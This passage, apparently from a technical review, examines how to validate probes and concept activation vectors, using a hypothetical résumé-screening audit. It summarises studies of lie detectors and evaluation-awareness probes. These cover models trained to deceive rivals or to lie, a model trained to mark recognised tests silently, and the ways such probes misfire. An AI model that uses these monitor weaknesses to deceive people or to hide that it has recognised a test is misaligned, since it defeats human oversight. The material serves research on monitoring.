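A probe's score can be compared with a floor, which is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the concept, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. Garg applied this method to published probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier using only short word sequences from the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' high scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the user. Probes for the coordinates of places around the world did better. Letter sequences in the place names explained 61% of the variance, and the probes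 recovered 63% to 77% of the gap between that floor and the ceiling.

The meaning of such a comparison depends on the baseline. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a score for gratitude in online comments and found that "topic" features explained 78% of its variance. They concluded that the score could largely be recovered from nuisance variables. But they derived the topic features from word counts, which would include words such as "thanks", and a gratitude score should respond to those words. Their baseline should have left such words out, and the auditor's should likewise leave out employment history.

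### Predicting activations from features

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of probing. Instead of predicting a feature from activations, their encoding probe predicts the activations from a set of features. They fit one regression with all the features and then refit it without the feature of interest. Each fit has an error on held-out data:

unexplained variance = squared prediction error / total squared variation of the activations

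If removing experience from the regression increases the error while age, gender and length remain, experience accounts for something in the activations that those features do not. If the error stays the same, the apparent contribution of experience may come entirely from its correlates.

Shen and colleagues used this method to separate grammar from vocabulary, which are correlated because many words almost always belong to one grammatical category. In the text model BERT and two versions of the speech model wav2vec2, removing the grammatical features increased the regression's error even when the word vectors remained. Grammar therefore contributed independently of vocabulary, though it contributed less.

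They also found information that was decodable but explained very little of the variance in the activations. In a version of wav2vec2 trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still predict speech sounds from the top layers. Removing the sound features from the encoding probe hardly changed its error in those layers, whereas removing speaker identity left almost all of the variance unexplained.

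A feature described with more numbers can explain more variance, so comparisons between different kinds of feature need care. When Shen and colleagues compressed their word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the measured contribution of vocabulary fell to about 57% of its original size. The method is also observational, and a feature that explains a small share of variance could still matter to the model's output.

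An encoding probe can show that the activations contain something specific to experience, but the auditor's own experience probe may still be detecting age. She therefore has to test the score she intends to use.

### An audit for named nuisances

The auditor should first list plausible nuisance variables, before looking at the results. For the nursing probe, these might be age, gender, résumé length, writing style and recruitment agency. She should count how often each one, even if it seems irrelevant to nursing, occurs with "experienced" in her training data.

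She should then balance the data so that each nuisance is equally common among experienced and inexperienced applicants. Balancing every combination soon becomes impractical, because five yes-or-no nuisances and the target make 64 groups, and some will be nearly empty with only a few thousand résumés. She can balance the most worrying nuisances jointly, try erasure for others, and use the conflict test on development data to choose among the resulting probes.

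The auditor should next edit résumés the probe has not seen, changing one nuisance feature at a time, in both directions. Someone who does not know the purpose of each edit should check that it leaves the applicant's experience unchanged. Placebo edits of about the same size show how much the score can be expected to move from rewording alone. The auditor should look at the absolute size of the shifts as well as their average, because an audit of one applicant's explanation depends on that applicant's score.

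A report should give the results of these checks alongside the probe's accuracy. For example, it might give an AUROC of 0.95, a shift of 0.07 of the class gap when only gender changes, and a shift of 0.02 under placebo edits. The acceptable sensitivity depends on the use. A shift of 0.07 would hardly affect a comparison between a veteran and a beginner, but it could reverse the order of two similar applicants. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that proposed text-based measures of social concepts and found that none fully demonstrated discriminant validity.

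These tests cover only the nuisances on the list, and the prompt is easy to leave off. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that probes for whether a model recognises a test may respond to the layout of benchmark questions. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), directions fitted on different questions with the same surrounding prompt text had a cosine of 0.9995, but changing the surrounding text reduced it to 0.37. If the hospital's auditor ran every résumé through the model with the same instructions, none of her held-out tests would show whether the probe depended on those instructions.

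## Probing for truth, deception and awareness of being tested

The hospital's auditor could ask people to read each résumé and label whether the applicant was experienced. But if she wants to know whether the model believed the reason it gave her, or had noticed that she was testing it, no annotator can supply the labels, because they describe the model's own state when it answered.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is therefore lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words without believing them. The paper surveys seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide things, and finds limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly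 denying. Verifying those beliefs is circular, because showing that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a prompt is a test, has the same problem. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that existing labels come from the model's answer when asked, the text of its reasoning, or the source and wording of the prompt. These sources can disagree. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and its predecessor 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor.

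Researchers therefore usually take the label from something they control, such as the instruction. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues inserted the same factual statement as the model's reply to a prompt to pretend to be honest and to a prompt to pretend to be deceptive, then trained a probe to distinguish the two cases. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true. The probe transferred to scenarios such as concealing insider trading, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, a strong result for a classifier trained on one-sentence facts. But its training label was whether the instruction was deceptive, and in many test scenarios the model lies when it has been given a deceptive instruction.

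### A secret bit for allies and rivals

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that separates labels of this kind. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for it. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival its opposite, using a letter code that changes on every trial. With L for 0 and K for 1, the four possible trials are:

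| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | L |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | K |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on ally trials only, with the secret bit as the label. The prescribed answer matches the secret bit on every ally trial, so using it as the label instead would have given the same fitted weights and scores. She cannot determine from her data whether she has a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

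On rival trials the two readings make opposite predictions. Write s₁ for the probe's score on a random rival trial with bit 1, and s₀ for its score on one with bit 0. Counting ties as half,

AUROC for the secret bit = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly where the bit is 0, so the trials swap places:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

On rival trials, a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1. Suppose the trials with bit 1 score 1 and 3, and those with bit 0 score 2 and 4. The bit-1 trial scores higher in one of the four possible pairs, so the probe has an AUROC of 0.25 for the truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

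Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, truth probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. Probes fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. But when the ally-trained probes are scored against the prescribed answer instead of the true one, their average AUROC is 0.994, so they detect the prescribed answer almost perfectly.

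The probes that scored 1.000 also had more training data, about 700 examples compared with 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The experiment therefore shows that a linear probe can still recover the bit, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Extra ally trials could not have shown what the probe measures, though, because the two labels agree on all of them.

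An ally-fitted probe does not always invert. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained with the same rewards, learned to give rivals one constant answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. The labels alone do not determine which reading a probe will follow. Reversing the sign of an inverted probe does not fix the problem, because the reversed probe would be wrong about allies.

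Jayabahu does not claim that the model believes the bit or uses it. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes fitted on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas they could read a stated bit by layer 4. This counts against simple copying, but in a repeat of that experiment the model deceived rivals only 54.5% of the time, so this is a different case from the model that always lied. As for use, pushing the always-lying model's activations along the direction that scored 1.000 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

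Instruction pairs can have the same ambiguity. If half the prompts ask for honesty and half for a lie, the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree in a share

γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

of the cases, where d is how often the model lies under each instruction. Gemma obeyed both instructions every time in Jayabahu's game, so γ was 1 and no trial could distinguish the labels. Llama lied in 11.8% of cases when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to lie, which gives a γ of 0.785. Only the remaining 21.5% of cases can show whether a probe follows the instruction or the lie.

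### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or model version and compare the scores. A lower score may then mean that the activations changed, or only that the new probe learned a different direction.

To test how much this matters, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions for dealing with rivals, ranging from a hint to think twice before revealing the bit to an unconditional order to lie. One instruction served as the reference. For the other 14, truth probes refitted on each instruction's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on the reference instruction and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14 instructions.

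The gap was widest for one instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both probes had classified every held-out ally trial for that instruction correctly, and both were applied to the same activations from the same rival trials, so the gap came entirely from how they were fitted. The model's behaviour does not explain the low score, because under another instruction it deceived rivals equally often, about 80% of the time, and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

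Frozen probes can also mislead, because they test only whether one direction still works in a new condition. When Jayabahu applied directions fitted on the stated bit to the version where Gemma had to work the bit out, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Refitted probes, which test whether any direction works, reached 1.000.

### Recognising a test

Probes for evaluation awareness usually contrast benchmark questions with ordinary user requests, which differ in layout as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested Llama-3.1-8B with four sets of prompts, one for each combination of purpose and layout. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote user requests as benchmark questions. Opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning, stood in for casually worded evaluation prompts. The table shows the percentage of each set that a probe classified as evaluation.

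| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | MuTual openings | User requests | Requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four sets | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

A probe trained on the usual data detected benchmark layout. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect on the probe.

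The results don't justify the paper's conclusion that the probe trained on all four sets learned the underlying concept. The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe could have scored well by recognising MuTual. The MuTual prompts are also single opening lines of dialogue, which give little sign of a test, and the paper itself calls the set an approximation.

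Probes that contrast explicit announcements of a test with descriptions of ordinary use depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* combined six wordings of each into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. It scored each pair's direction by its AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, then correlated the scores with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair. Three pairs with the same test announcement but different descriptions of ordinary use gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

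Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but the slopes largely replicated on separate halves of the test items, so noise in the items does not explain the spread. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends with model size, and both results fall within this range. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores.

The standard test items are also a weakness, because a classifier that saw only which words occurred in them could separate tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.993. These results concern the measurement and leave open whether models represent being tested.

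*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 pairs of prompts and argues that the probe is unlikely to pick up unrelated features because the prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic. Matching removes obvious differences within a pair, but researchers still have to choose the wording of the part that differs, and changing only that part was enough to reverse the trend in Qwen2.5.

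Donnelly and colleagues tried to obtain a better label by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. A system prompt denying that the interaction was a test brought the symbol's frequency below 1% on every dataset where they tried it, so the model's use of the symbol does depend on the idea of evaluation. They then checked whether ten linear probes, built on the original model, could predict the symbol before it appeared. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. The four probes built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, but the opening word of the prompt predicted the symbol better there, at 0.973.

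The symbol is an imperfect label too. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, so it mostly indicates that the model recognized an exam question. A probe for suspicion about a user's motives could score badly against this label and still measure what its builders intended.

### Falsehoods told in character

A model playing a role can say something false without trying to mislead anyone. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on harmless falsehoods from Llama-3.3-70B. One probe was trained on the instruction pairs and the other on role-play scenarios in which a character has a motive to lie. In the recital test, the model plays an actor who has to repeat a given line, such as a student's excuse that a grandmother had surgery.

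Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of replies as deceptive when the model was reciting, being sarcastic, giving only wrong answers as a game or answering counterfactually. When the model paraphrased or translated deceptive lines, the probes flagged fewer than 36% of replies. Deceptive content alone therefore does not explain the false alarms. When the model expressed a medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of replies and the instruction-pair probe flagged 4%. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes and conditions.

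*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 8,916 replies from three models. Each model answered factual questions twice, correctly as a helpful assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther. Because a detector could identify the false replies from the system prompt alone, the researchers also placed both replies after the character's prompt. A separate test compared true replies that broke an instruction with false replies that followed it. For example, one prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the replies were "(13)" and "[11]".

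The table gives AUROCs for ranking true replies above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B, for five of the eight existing probes and a new one.

| Training contrast | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or deceptive instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
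| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True or false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True or false statements, plus orders to answer falsely (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

With a shared prompt, the instruction probe fell below chance, and all five existing probes tended to rate the obedient falsehood as more truthful than the disobedient truth. For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, and labelled both answers by whether they were true. Its perfect score against compliance is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to break the link between truth and compliance. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because it had not trained on any of them.

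Gupta and colleagues count the peasant's mistakes as honest because the model is openly playing a part. But von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant. A probe that flags the peasant's mistakes as lies is therefore wrong only under the first definition. The activations don't show which definition to use, so an auditor has to choose one before she can state her probe's error rate.

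A lie and an honest reply can use the same words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier checks had shown that it knew. In Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A standard probe for deceptive instructions scored 0.12 at the layer the benchmark uses.

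Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by inserting the same denials after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer. They used the difference in average activations between the two cases as their direction. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. They labeled the denials by testing what the model could answer, which is easier to check than what it intended.

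### Probes for one kind of deception

Some probes may transfer badly because deception takes different forms inside a model. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues argue this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), using about 2,000 instruction-pair probes for Gemma-2-9B. The choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. They also wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689 with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' prompts, 0.721 with the best single probe, and 0.797 with the best specialised probe for each dataset.

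Natarajan and colleagues chose those specialised probes after seeing the results, which inflates the last figure. The highest of 16 scores is usually partly luck. But when they picked the best probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On synthetic data, where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases. It ranked among the top three probes for its kind of deception in only eight cases, so the specialised probes probably detect many of the same things.

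They conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive. Jayabahu's results suggest a simpler possibility, that the probes detect deceptive instructions. When he inserted replies that stated no value, and so could not be lies, probes still distinguished deceptive instructions from honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new trials and wordings. A probe that detects deceptive instructions can still help someone monitor for misbehaviour, but it cannot confirm that a particular reply is a lie.

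Cooney and colleagues' results support a similar limit. They replicated Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' headline result that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. After they corrected how the released code set the threshold, the figure was 73.2%. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models. They did much worse on 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning confirmed that they knew the truth. Median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 for the two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities. Cooney and colleagues think such detectors may still help as one tool among several, but not to support confident claims about what a model believes, and an auditor who marks an explanation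 as a lie because a probe fired is making such a claim.

### Fitting and comparing the probes

An auditor's list of nuisances should cover anything else her label might stand for, such as the instruction, the prescribed answer, the most likely answer or the format of the prompt. Her training and test data should both include contexts where these don't match the concept. To detect false statements about applicants, the hospital's auditor needs both cases where the instructions call for the false statement and cases where they call for the true one, with the résumé determining which statement is true.

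She should also count the cases where the two labels disagree. If they agree in 95% of cases, she needs about 500 trials to expect 25 in which they differ. Collecting them may be impossible for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving, because there are no labelled examples of its deception. If a truth probe scores below chance on such a model, that is not enough to show that the truth is no longer represented in its activations.

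A researcher comparing prompts or successive versions of one model should score every condition with the same frozen probe and also report the scores from refitted probes. Unrelated models do not share an activation space, so she cannot use one model's frozen probe on another. For those comparisons, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* recommends reporting the score for every prompt wording. It estimates that ranking models reliably takes about nine wordings if the models differ as much as published scores imply. The differences it measured among the Qwen2.5 models were much smaller, and no number of wordings would have been enough to rank them reliably.

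## Scoring a concept's importance with concept activation vectors

Even if a probe tracks only experience, the hospital's auditor can't tell from it whether the model uses experience in its recommendations. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which estimates this from a probe's direction. TCAV became popular for explaining image classifiers, but it can be applied to other networks too.

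### How TCAV works

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. She proceeds as follows:

1. She collects pictures of striped objects and a set of random pictures.
2. She runs both sets through the network, stores the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.
3. She scales the classifier's weights to length 1. The result is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
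4. For each zebra picture, she computes the gradient of the network's zebra score, which lists how fast the score rises as each entry of the activation increases. The product S = gradient · v is the directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along v.
5. She counts the zebra pictures for which S is positive. If there are 80 out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8.

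A score near 1 is supposed to mean that stripes make "zebra" more likely, and a score near 0 that they make it less likely. A score of 0.5 counts as neutral.

Any two sets of pictures will produce some vector, even if they have nothing to do with stripes. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, each time against a new batch of random pictures. They keep the result only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. Some later studies instead compare the scores with those of vectors trained on random data.

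TCAV looked like evidence that a model used a concept because the gradient depends on what the later layers do with the activation. A probe can detect information that no later layer uses, but the derivative along a direction is zero if no later layer uses that direction.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a task where they could roughly check the answer. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different rates of wrong captions. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, which should be higher the more the network had relied on the pictures. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers. By contrast, 50 people who looked at heat maps of influential pixels identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The test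 was favourable to TCAV, however, because the caption vectors came from captions on scrambled pixels, which kept the picture out of the vectors. Auditors can rarely separate two concepts so cleanly.

### A concept that the output ignores

TCAV can fail even with a perfect probe, as in the following example. Let s be 1 for experienced applicants and 0 for the rest, and let n be 1 for long résumés and 0 for short ones. Suppose s and n are independent, the activation is h = (s + n, n), and the model's score for recommending an applicant is n. The score is then higher for long résumés and does not depend on experience.

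| Experience s | Length n | Activation h | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |

The weights (1, −1) decode experience perfectly, because (s + n) − n = s. The model's score is the second entry of h, so its gradient is (0, 1) everywhere. The derivative along the decoder is 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1, or about −0.71 after scaling the decoder to length 1. It is negative for every applicant, so the TCAV score is 0, and the auditor would conclude that experience always counts against applicants. The significance test would not catch this error, because retraining would produce the same decoder and the same score every time.

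The derivative correctly measures how the model's score changes when h moves along (1, −1). But that move lowers n by 1 and raises s by 2, which no change in experience alone would do. Gaining experience moves h by (1, 0), which leaves the score unchanged.

The difference of class means gives this second direction. Experienced applicants average (1.5, 0.5) and the others (0.5, 0.5), so the difference is (1, 0), and the derivative along it is zero.

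### Weights that decode and patterns that a signal produces

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain imaging with two sensors. One records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, giving both equally large weights. A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where the brain signal originates could cut in the wrong place.

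Haufe and colleagues call the decoding weights a filter and the signal's effect on the measurements a pattern. A filter must pick up the signal and cancel interference, so its weights depend on both. In another of their examples, a sensor with the same average in both classes gets twice the weight of the informative sensor. Including the first sensor raises the correlation between the classifier's score and the true class from 0.83 to 0.92.

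For a single signal, they convert a filter w into a pattern a with

a ∝ Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. In the résumé example, s and n each have a variance of 0.25, so Σ has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.25, 0), which points along (1, 0), like the difference of means.

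*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applied this distinction to CAVs. The researchers built a two-dimensional model that ignores a concept and rotated the direction of the unrelated noise. The model's apparent sensitivity to the concept changed with the noise when they used classifier weights as the CAV, but stayed at zero when they used the difference of means. They then inserted artificial concepts into images to measure the true direction in which each one moved the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, the difference of means was closer to this direction, although the classifier weights separated the examples better. An auditor who picks the vector with the higher AUROC may therefore pick the worse one for TCAV.

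### When the concept has correlates

The difference of means works in the résumé example only because experience and length are independent. If 90% of experienced applicants and 10% of the others have long résumés, the difference also picks up length, as it picked up age in the earlier example, and becomes (1.8, 0.8). The derivative along it is 0.8 before scaling, so the TCAV score is 1, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that experience always helps. The decoder (1, −1) still gives a score of 0, which is the opposite answer and also wrong. If the model had written "I relied on her experience", the difference of means would have supported a false explanation.

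Haufe and colleagues' conversion has the same limitation. It assumes that everything else in the measurements is uncorrelated with the signal, so anything that tends to accompany the signal becomes part of its pattern. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives a real example from a set of celebrity photographs, where beards and neckties have similar CAVs because both occur mostly in pictures of men. In the résumé example, balancing the concept examples, as the auditor would for an ordinary probe, restores the direction (1, 0).

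Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, looked for such errors in a skin-cancer classifier that had never seen a timestamp in training. They audited it with sets of images in which timestamps were increasingly correlated with another artifact that it did rely on. Timestamps received about 9% of the total importance with the difference of means, and between 0.5% and 11% with classifier weights. A network can react to something it never saw in training, so a score above zero is not necessarily wrong. But the skin-cancer classifier was the same in every audit, so the variation between 0.5% and 11% must come from the audit data. The 9% score is harder to attribute to the correlation, since it hardly changed as the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.95.

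Rane and colleagues' alternative analyzes all the concepts together and measures how much of a layer's variance each one explains, much as Shen and colleagues' encoding probe does. By this measure, timestamps explained less than 1% of the variance. When several concepts could explain the same variance, the method assigns it to the strongest contributor, a convention that could be wrong in a particular case.

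### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, built deliberately misaligned probes. For the concept "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on an image network's activations and collected its false positives, the pictures without horses that it classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other pictures without horses. They tested the second probe on detecting horses, although none of its training pictures contained one.

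Across 148 concepts, the misaligned probes averaged 74% accuracy and the ordinary ones 81%. The directions of the two probes for each concept had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on correlates such as pastures. But part of the similarity is built in, because they selected the false alarms for scoring high on the first probe. The second probe would therefore tend to find the same direction, whatever that direction measured. The experiment does show that probes can average 74% accuracy without any examples of the concept.

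They propose three kinds of measure to report alongside accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test pictures with randomly replaced backgrounds, such as a horse on a beach.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the probe's score that come from the part of the picture containing the object.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little the score moves when an edit leaves the concept in place, for example by flipping the picture. If the edit changes the activation by Δz, the robustness is 1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖, averaged over pictures, where ‖Δz‖ is the length of the change.

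The table compares three ways to find a concept's direction from 50 positive and 50 negative training pictures per concept. The last method trains the probe to match outlines of the object.

| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
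| Matching outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |

With new backgrounds, the first two methods did little better than guessing. Reliance on the old background may not explain the whole drop, since pasting in a new one may disrupt the network in other ways. The robustness column is less informative than it looks because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so even an arbitrary vector would score close to 1.

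More training data improved the classifier weights but not the difference of means. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show a pasture and one shows a beach, the beach picture barely changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it.

Imperfect vectors can still give sensible TCAV scores. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the concept "dog" on all 1,000 classes of their network, the derivative was positive about 70% of the time for dog breeds and about half the time for most other classes. But several late layers showed no clear peak for dogs, so an analyst who chose one of those layers would have missed the effect.

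### The choice of concept examples

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much a CAV depends on the pictures used to define the concept. They trained vectors for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, once on each of two public collections of labelled pictures. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on one collection and 0.88 on the other. But the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.08 (−0.02 for "rock").

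The collections differ in content: dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other. The difference between filters and patterns may also contribute, because classifier weights depend on what they have to cancel, which varies with the pictures. In either case, an analyst could get a different TCAV score by using a different dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept examples that resemble the model's training data. The hospital's auditor probably can't see that data, but résumés from real applications are a reasonable substitute.

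They also question whether networks base their decisions on the concepts in these explanations. One explanation for "bathroom" used toilets, showers and bathtubs, all of which were harder to predict from a network's activations than "bathroom". If the network had recognised bathrooms by first recognising those objects, one would expect the objects to be easier to predict.

### Classifiers trained to use one concept

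A more direct test of TCAV is to train a model to use a particular concept and see whether TCAV finds it. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one feature of skin lesions. They paired the training images so that those with and without the feature differed little in six other features. TCAV passed if, in at least six of eight settings, the right feature had the highest score and that score differed significantly from the scores of random vectors. It passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers. The default version in Captum, a software library, passed for none of the three classifiers they tried it on, and 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1. TCAV counts only the sign of the derivative, so a tiny effect in the same direction on every image gets the same score as a large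 one.

A rival method passed for all 16. It tried to vary one feature at a time with an image generator and recorded how the classifier's output changed, but the edits often changed other features too.

One TCAV success was circular. Rahman and colleagues trained another classifier to detect a bluish veil over the lesion, but their automatic labeling almost never detected one. The two groups of training images therefore differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label, but by more than 1.1 in two other features. The image generator showed that the classifier responded mainly to features other than the veil. TCAV still passed it as a veil detector, because the concept examples came from the same automatic labels and had the same confounds. Anyone who tests TCAV this way should label the concept examples and the classifier's training data independently.

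### Scoring an explanation made of concepts

Some methods explain a model's output by listing concepts and scoring the importance of each. To grade such an explanation, researchers often compute an output from it with a formula called a surrogate, then compare that output with the model's. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that the grade can depend more on the surrogate than on the explanation.

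Kumar and Ahuja compared three surrogates on a network that classifies objects. The first reconstructs the activation from the concept scores and passes it to the network's own final layer. The second does the same with an additional trained network of about a million parameters. Neither uses the importance numbers. The third, their own, multiplies each concept score by that concept's importance and adds up the results.

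As a check, they made a perfect explanation from the weights of the network's final layer, then replaced parts of it with random numbers. The table shows the share of probability that each surrogate assigned to different classes than the model did, where 0 means perfect agreement.

| Explanation | Reconstruction | Reconstruction with trained network | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
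| Random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

An explanation with random importances received a perfect grade under the reconstruction surrogate. Under the surrogate with the trained network, a completely random explanation received the best grade, presumably because the extra network, like a flexible probe, could learn to produce the right outputs from almost any input.

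Kumar and Ahuja then used the weighted sum to grade seven methods that discover concepts automatically. On the object classifier, the errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.932. One method's explanations led to the same top class as the model in 98.9% of cases but misplaced 63% of the probability, so they would have looked almost perfect if judged only on the top class.

Their measure applies only to the final layer, where the network's computation is exactly a weighted sum. At earlier layers, a poor grade could mean that the explanation is wrong or that a weighted sum is too simple. Their check with random numbers is useful more widely. If an auditor replaces the importances in an explanation with random ones and its grade doesn't fall, the grade is no evidence that the original importances were right.

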